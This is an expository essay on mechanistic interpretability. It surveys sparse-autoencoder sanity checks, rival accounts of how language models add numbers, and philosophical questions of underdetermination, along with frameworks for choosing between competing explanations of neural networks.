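In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze its atoms or its encoder weights at random values, or let the atoms move only slightly, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B. These restricted versions scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on editing one fact without changing others (0.73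 against 0.72).

The version with limited movement could still learn a good deal. Each atom only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allowed a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every feature is close to perpendicular to an atom's starting direction.

Their synthetic experiment is harder to dismiss because it shows that autoencoders can fail even when their assumptions hold. They generated data as sparse sums of directions from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and used a dictionary of the right size. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%,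 while the other three still recovered almost none.

### How language models add

Three accounts of addition show how a researcher's choice of what to describe affects the explanation. Researchers had already disagreed about the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms in small networks trained on modular addition, but pretrained language models learn to do ordinary addition, such as 36 + 59, from text.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues swapped activations between prompts to find arithmetic circuits in two Llama 3 models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, then recorded which inputs activate each important unit. About 1.5% of the units in each feedforward layer were enough for most of the models' accuracy. Roughly nine in ten of the important units they examined followed a simple rule. One unit might be active when the answer lies between 80 and 99, and another when it ends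 in 5. Each raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule. They call this a "bag of heuristics" because the right answer comes from many partial rules rather than a general procedure.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described whole activation vectors in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B as the models added numbers from 0 to 99. A helix combining a straight line with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 fitted the vectors for the numbers well. When the researchers replaced the vectors with the fitted versions, the models kept much of their ability to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for the sum, much as the clock algorithm combines two angles. In GPT-J, about 1% of the units accounted for roughly 80% of the performance.

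In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the feedforward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder and traced how its sparse features influence each other. For 36 + 59, they found parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together the paths give 95. The method traces individual prompts, so it doesn't give a share of all sums that could be compared with the other figures.

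These accounts are more compatible than their titles make them seem. A wave with period 10 has the same value for all numbers with the same last digit, while a wave with period 100 reflects rough size. Suppose each wave gives every possible answer to 36 + 59 a score, equal to the cosine, at that wave's period, of the answer's distance from 95. The right answer then has a total of 2, while 85, 94 and 96 each have about 1.81. Both waves are needed because the shorter one gives 95 and 85 the same score, and the longer one gives 95 and 94 nearly the same score. Claude's two paths divide the work in the same way, with one handling the last digit and the other the rough size.

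The heuristics can also be built from waves. If a unit receives the period-10 wave for the sum, subtracts 0.9 and applies ReLU, it is active only when the sum ends in 5, because the wave is at most 0.81 for any other last digit. Researchers could correctly describe this unit as either a heuristic or a step in a trigonometric algorithm.

The teams disagree about whether the models have a general procedure for addition. A helix for the sum should work for any pair of numbers in its range, whereas a collection of separate rules could leave gaps where few rules apply. Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the first two teams both studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. Researchers could fit the wave formula to each unit on some pairs of numbers and test its predictions on others. Accurate predictions would support a general procedure, while a formula that works only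 on the pairs used to fit it would support the heuristics. The evidence for parallel paths comes from Claude, which may add differently from the other two models.

### A proposal for symbolic structure

Subtraction adds a complication, because 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same numbers in a different order. If an activation vector were a plain sum of one vector for each item, the two expressions would have the same vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve this problem by combining each item with its position. They note that sparse autoencoders, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) and analogies made by adding and subtracting word vectors all treat a representation as a sum of concept vectors. Their scheme keeps the sum and changes what goes into it:

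W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Each f is a vector for an item, or filler, and each r is a vector for its position, or role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r. As a minimal case, let the fillers be the plain numbers 4 and 7, and let the roles be (1, 1) for the first position and (1, −1) for the second. Leaving out W and b, 4 − 7 becomes

4 × (1, 1) + 7 × (1, −1) = (11, −3)

and 7 − 4 becomes (11, 3). The first entry is the plain sum, which is the same for both, and the second records the order.

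To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues specified the fillers and roles for each input and trained a model of this form to imitate a network's activations. They report that replacing the real activations with the imitations caused little or no change in the network's behaviour. They found the structure in small networks of three architectures and in seven language models, including GPT-2 XL and Gemma 3 27B. They studied GPT-OSS-20b most closely, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

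The researchers could also edit the structure. For the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A successful edit is stronger evidence than a close fit, because the rest of the network has to respond correctly to a vector the researchers constructed.

A sparse autoencoder could represent the same sentences with a separate atom for each pairing of word and role, such as "scientist as subject". With 1,000 words and ten roles, it would need 10,000 atoms, whereas the symbolic scheme needs 1,010 vectors. The two accounts also predict different results for new combinations. McCoy and colleagues fitted their model to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the model still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. Unrelated atoms for each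 pairing would not allow this, so the result supports the claim that networks combine words and roles systematically.

Researchers using the method must still assume a set of roles. If every list has five items, numbering the positions from the left gives exactly the same fit as numbering them from the right, because the second position from the left is always the fourth from the right. Researchers need lists of different lengths to tell which numbering, if either, the network uses.

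## Whether having several explanations is a problem

People who agree that a network has several explanations may still disagree about whether that is a problem. Some explanations differ only in wording or detail, while others contradict each other.

### Compatible accounts and rivals

Physics has a clear case of harmless variety. Suppose a mass m slides on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and with velocity v. Lagrangian mechanics starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, L = ½mv² − ½kx², and requires

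d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

This gives mass × acceleration = −kx. Hamiltonian mechanics starts from the total energy, H = p²/2m + ½kx², where p is the momentum mv. In this formulation, x changes at the rate ∂H/∂p = p/m and p changes at the rate −∂H/∂x = −kx, which is the same equation of motion. Philosophers still argue about whether the two formulations describe the world as having the same structure, but no measurement of the spring could favour one over the other.

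Accounts can also be compatible because they answer different questions, as a limit on training speed and a wavelet description do, or because they describe the same system at different levels of detail. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three such levels in *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because shoppers expect prices to combine that way. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and which steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the gears or transistors. A manufacturer can replace gears with transistors and keep the algorithm, so a description of the carrying does not conflict with a description of the gears.

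Explanations can compete when they belong to the same level of Marr's scheme. The clock and the pizza compete because both describe the steps by which the same units combine two angles. Neither competes with the more abstract template that McCracken and colleagues proposed, so Marr's middle level must itself contain several levels.

Two accounts are rivals if they address the same question at the same level and predict different results for at least one input or intervention. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from such a pair, the matrix and coset accounts of networks that combine permutations. It warns that without criteria for choosing, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences.

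### Underdetermination

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it does not settle whether to accept that theory or another. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (English translation, 1954), the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists always test a group of hypotheses together. If a prediction fails, at least one hypothesis is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses*, 1975).

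*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a case from neuroscience that fits Duhem's argument. When experimenters briefly silenced a region of a zebra finch's brain, its song broke down at once. After permanent damage to the same region, the song deteriorated and then recovered. Concluding from the sudden failure that the region was essential for singing required assuming that silencing it affected nothing else. That assumption was false, because the sudden change disrupted circuits downstream. Ablations of networks depend on similar assumptions. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads and performance hardly fell, the result could have meant that those heads were unimportant or that other heads had taken over.

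W. V. O. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He denied that each meaningful statement has its own connection to experience, and argued that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, distinguishes this thesis from Duhem's, which concerned physics rather than all knowledge. In 1975 Quine discussed a more troubling possibility, that two conflicting theories might fit every possible observation. No evidence could then decide between them, whereas Duhem's problem is which hypothesis to blame for a failed prediction.

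Researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, so the right test can often distinguish explanations that had seemed equally good. Sutter and colleagues describe a case where swapping activations could never distinguish the explanations, but their theorem assumes no restrictions on the choice of alignment map.

### One true decomposition, or many

Some researchers expect a network to have natural parts. Williams and colleagues quote reviews that describe the goal of mechanistic interpretability as finding "the true, disentangled features" or "carving neural networks at their joints". This expectation is reasonable because training produces a definite mechanism. A network that handles millions of inputs with limited parameters also presumably reuses some of its computations. If natural parts exist, feature splitting and disagreement between random seeds are faults in the tools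 that better tools should remove.

However, gradient descent need not produce a network that divides neatly into parts. The true parts would also be hard to recognise because, as Simon and colleagues point out, interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a less demanding position, structuralism, which goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Poincaré observed that scientific revolutions often replace the entities in a theory but keep the relations between them, and structuralists conclude that knowledge concerns those relations. A structuralist would report the region jointly covered by the unstable atoms that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, and treat the choice of atoms as a convention. This comes close to what Charles asked for, but it requires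 researchers to know which changes of description do not change the facts.

Williams and colleagues argue against searching for one true decomposition, because mechanisms are nested inside other mechanisms. A neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a single step and then explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real or more mechanistic than the other. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This view works well for an "Einstein" feature that splits into "scientist" and "German", but less well for the clock and pizza algorithms, or for two dictionaries of the same size that differ only in their random seed, since neither dictionary is nested in the other.

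Williams and colleagues suggest separating such rivals by looking for behaviour that only one of the algorithms would produce, especially in unusual cases. For a pizza network with a single frequency, a researcher could test pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza algorithm should fail but the clock algorithm should not.

The philosopher Ronald Giere defended another kind of pluralism, based on colour vision, in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006). Most people have three types of colour receptor and see a ripe tomato and its leaves as clearly different colours. Some people with only two types see them as similar. Neither group is mistaken, because each reports how the light affects its kind of visual system. Giere argued that scientific instruments and theories work the same way, so even a well-supported claim holds only within some perspective. This fits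 Charles's frames well, but it can make rival explanations look compatible too easily. Adding "according to the clock account" and "according to the pizza account" to two conflicting predictions removes the contradiction between the sentences, but the network will still produce only one of the predicted outputs.

Realism does not have to require an exact match either. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns to language models. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. A rule of grammar could therefore be real in a language model even if no circuit implements it exactly. The paper expresses enthusiasm for mechanistic research but doubt that it will clearly show which algorithms are the real ones. That doubt seems justified, because two different patterns can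 both shorten the description of the same data.

Pragmatists avoid the issue by asking only whether an explanation helps people predict and control a network. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues called for "a pragmatic vision for interpretability". An advantage of this approach is that anyone can check whether an explanation improved a result. But people need explanations most in situations they have not yet tested, and two accounts that worked equally well in the past may lead to different repairs when something new goes wrong. A pragmatist can sensibly add the new situation to the list of tests, but someone then has to decide which tests belong on the list.

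### The dead salmon

Maxime Méloux and three colleagues made that decision part of a statistical framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to track the task.

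The neuroscientists had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, 10,000 tests on pure noise will produce about ten false positives.

Méloux's team got a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Some combinations of its activations were correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these weak correlations, but it is harder to dismiss the fact that a linear probe trained on the random model's activations could predict a review's sentiment better than chance. The probe could do this because random layers preserve some of the information in the words.

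The team therefore proposes comparing each finding with the results of the same analysis on randomised networks. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks scores as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. When the team probed the trained BERT for sentiment, every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, but the probe's success on them is not evidence that training put it there.

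A random baseline removes some false discoveries but cannot choose between two explanations that both beat it. For that, the team asks researchers to specify three things:

- the questions an explanation has to answer, and how much each one counts (for example, "what is the output if this activation is set to 1?")
- the class of allowed explanations, such as circuits or linear probes
- the measure of error

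An explanation's score is its average error over the questions. Once a researcher has fixed all three, finding the best explanation becomes a statistical inference problem with an objective answer. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest average error, ignoring differences the researcher has agreed in advance not to count. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them.

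Many existing measures fit this scheme. For example, the interchange intervention accuracy used in causal alignment is 1 minus the average error when the questions are swaps, the allowed explanations are alignments with a proposed algorithm, and each wrong output counts as an error of 1. The scheme separates two causes of ties. With probes and sparse autoencoders, ties often arise from too few constraints, so restricting the allowed explanations helps. Ties in circuit searches often arise because the network has several pathways that are each sufficient, and the remedy is to ask more questions.

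The framework clearly improves reporting, but the objective answer depends on three choices that are not objective. Mahale's study of analysis settings showed how much such choices can matter. Two researchers could both follow the framework correctly and still reach incompatible conclusions because they chose different questions. The team concedes that nobody can derive the right choices without reference to a purpose, and that a researcher could make choices that favour a preferred explanation, but replies that readers would at least see what was chosen. This makes the disagreement easier to locate, but researchers still have to argue about which questions matter.

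The team's reply to realists is stronger. The team allows that a network may implement one particular algorithm, but argues that anyone who hopes to discover it needs evidence that singles it out. Identifiability therefore matters to realists as much as to pragmatists.

### Ways to choose between rivals

Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, and draw them from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Some of these virtues concern the fit to data. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data its author used, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that its author had not seen. Co-explanation measures how well it connects separate observations:

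log [P(all the data) / product of P(each observation)]

If an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of ½ but implies that they always occur together, their joint probability is ½ instead of ¼, so co-explanation is 1 bit. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase its accuracy by more than it increases its complexity.

Simplicity is the most difficult virtue to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three measures of it, which are the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation. A network that adds modulo 113 could be explained by a table of all 12,769 answers or by a clock with five frequencies. If the table counts as one entity and the clock as five, the table is simpler. Written out, the table takes about 87,000 bits, far more than the clock. But a program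 of one or two lines can generate the whole table, so the table is very simple by the third measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability still lacks a suitable definition of simplicity and that virtues can conflict. They suggest looking for the best available trade-offs, which rules out some explanations but may leave several.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) choose between explanations by adding the length of each one to the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from it. In practice, they set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

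They divide the length of an explanation into two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the model's components and connections, which a computer can calculate. The second is the number needed to relate those components to concepts a person already has, which depends on the person. A new decomposition that saves 100 bits in the first part but adds 150 to the second makes the explanation worse. The formula therefore includes the reader's background, which Charles also remarked on, because someone who knows trigonometry needs less help to understand the clock. Gauderis and colleagues show that a shorter description of the components guarantees a better explanation if the measure of length already favours components that people find easy to interpret. That condition is demanding, and different people may need different measures.

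A different approach is to ask whether two explanations are rivals at all. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two explanations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Their algorithm tests this without anyone having to write the explanations down:

1. Create variants of each model by changing components outside the circuit for the task. These changes should leave the explanation intact.
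2. Measure how well a linear transformation can convert the activations of one variant into those of another.
3. Check whether variants of the same model are closer to each other than to the other model. If similarity cannot tell them apart, the score is 1. If it always can, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms, making 100 transformers for each. The algorithms check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. Scores were high between transformers with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two, which matches earlier reports that the families use different circuits.

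These are good results for a method that needs no description of the algorithm, and researchers could use it to study a small model in place of a large one. But the method must start from a circuit, so that the experimenter knows which components are safe to change. Two analysts often start from different circuits, so they may create different variants and get different scores. The linear comparison could also miss an algorithm that two models share but encode in non-linearly related ways.

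Hu and colleagues address an earlier decision, which is what to describe. They advise researchers to treat the unit of analysis, whether a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons, as a hypothesis. If a single unit appears to represent something, researchers should remove it and check whether the rest of the population still carries the information. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still read information about a task from the population after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. If a pattern across many units seems important, researchers should check whether a few of those units would be enough. Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for whatever stays the same across training runs and model sizes, and then reconsidering the original unit. This advice is easy to follow and would have exposed several of the problems with sparse autoencoders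 sooner. It doesn't cover when to stop, or what to do if two units of analysis pass these checks equally well.

### Two criteria applied to one pair

An example from Méloux's team is small enough to apply these criteria by hand. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Compare two explanations:

- "A alone": the output copies A, and B has no effect.
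- "A or B": the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

The explanations "A alone" and "A or B" are both always right on ordinary inputs, but they still conflict. If X is 0 and an experimenter sets B to 1, "A or B" correctly predicts that the network outputs 1, while "A alone" predicts 0. They are also not equivalent under Sun and Toneva's definition, because a network that ignores B would fit "A alone" but not "A or B".

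Now suppose the analyst asks five equally weighted questions: what is the output normally, with A set to 0, with A set to 1, with B set to 0, and with B set to 1? "A alone" is wrong half the time when A is set to 0, because B still carries X to the output, and half the time when B is set to 1. Its average error is therefore (½ + ½)/5 = 0.2, while "A or B" has zero error. The table applies two criteria, the shortest-description rule, simplified to counting components, and fruitfulness, with the answers to the five questions as the new data.

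| Questions and permitted error | Shortest description | Fruitfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs only, no error | A alone | Tie |
| All five questions, no error | A or B | A or B |
| All five questions, average error up to 0.25 | A alone | A or B |

The criteria lead to the same choice only in the middle row. With ordinary inputs, preferring the shorter explanation leads to one that is wrong about what B can do. With a generous error limit, it leads to the same explanation even after experiments have contradicted it. Fruitfulness rules out "A alone" once an intervention contradicts it, because an explanation without any randomness gives a contradicted result a probability of zero. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this problem by letting analysts measure error over interventions and by defining a stricter standard that covers each component an explanation describes. But the analyst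 still has to choose the interventions and the error limit.

"A alone" and "B alone" are equally short and make the same number of errors. Méloux et al. prove that we cannot choose between them using any preference that treats A and B alike. An analyst who has only ordinary inputs should therefore report that either unit is sufficient, rather than name whichever one the search found first.

Brains can contain similar redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice in which both sides of a motor region became active before a planned movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Together, the two experiments showed that either side can maintain the plan and help restore it in the other. The first experiment alone might have suggested that each side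 restores its own activity. The experimenters knew which two parts to silence together, but in a large artificial network the redundant pathways may differ from one input to the next, and finding the interventions that would separate them is an open problem.
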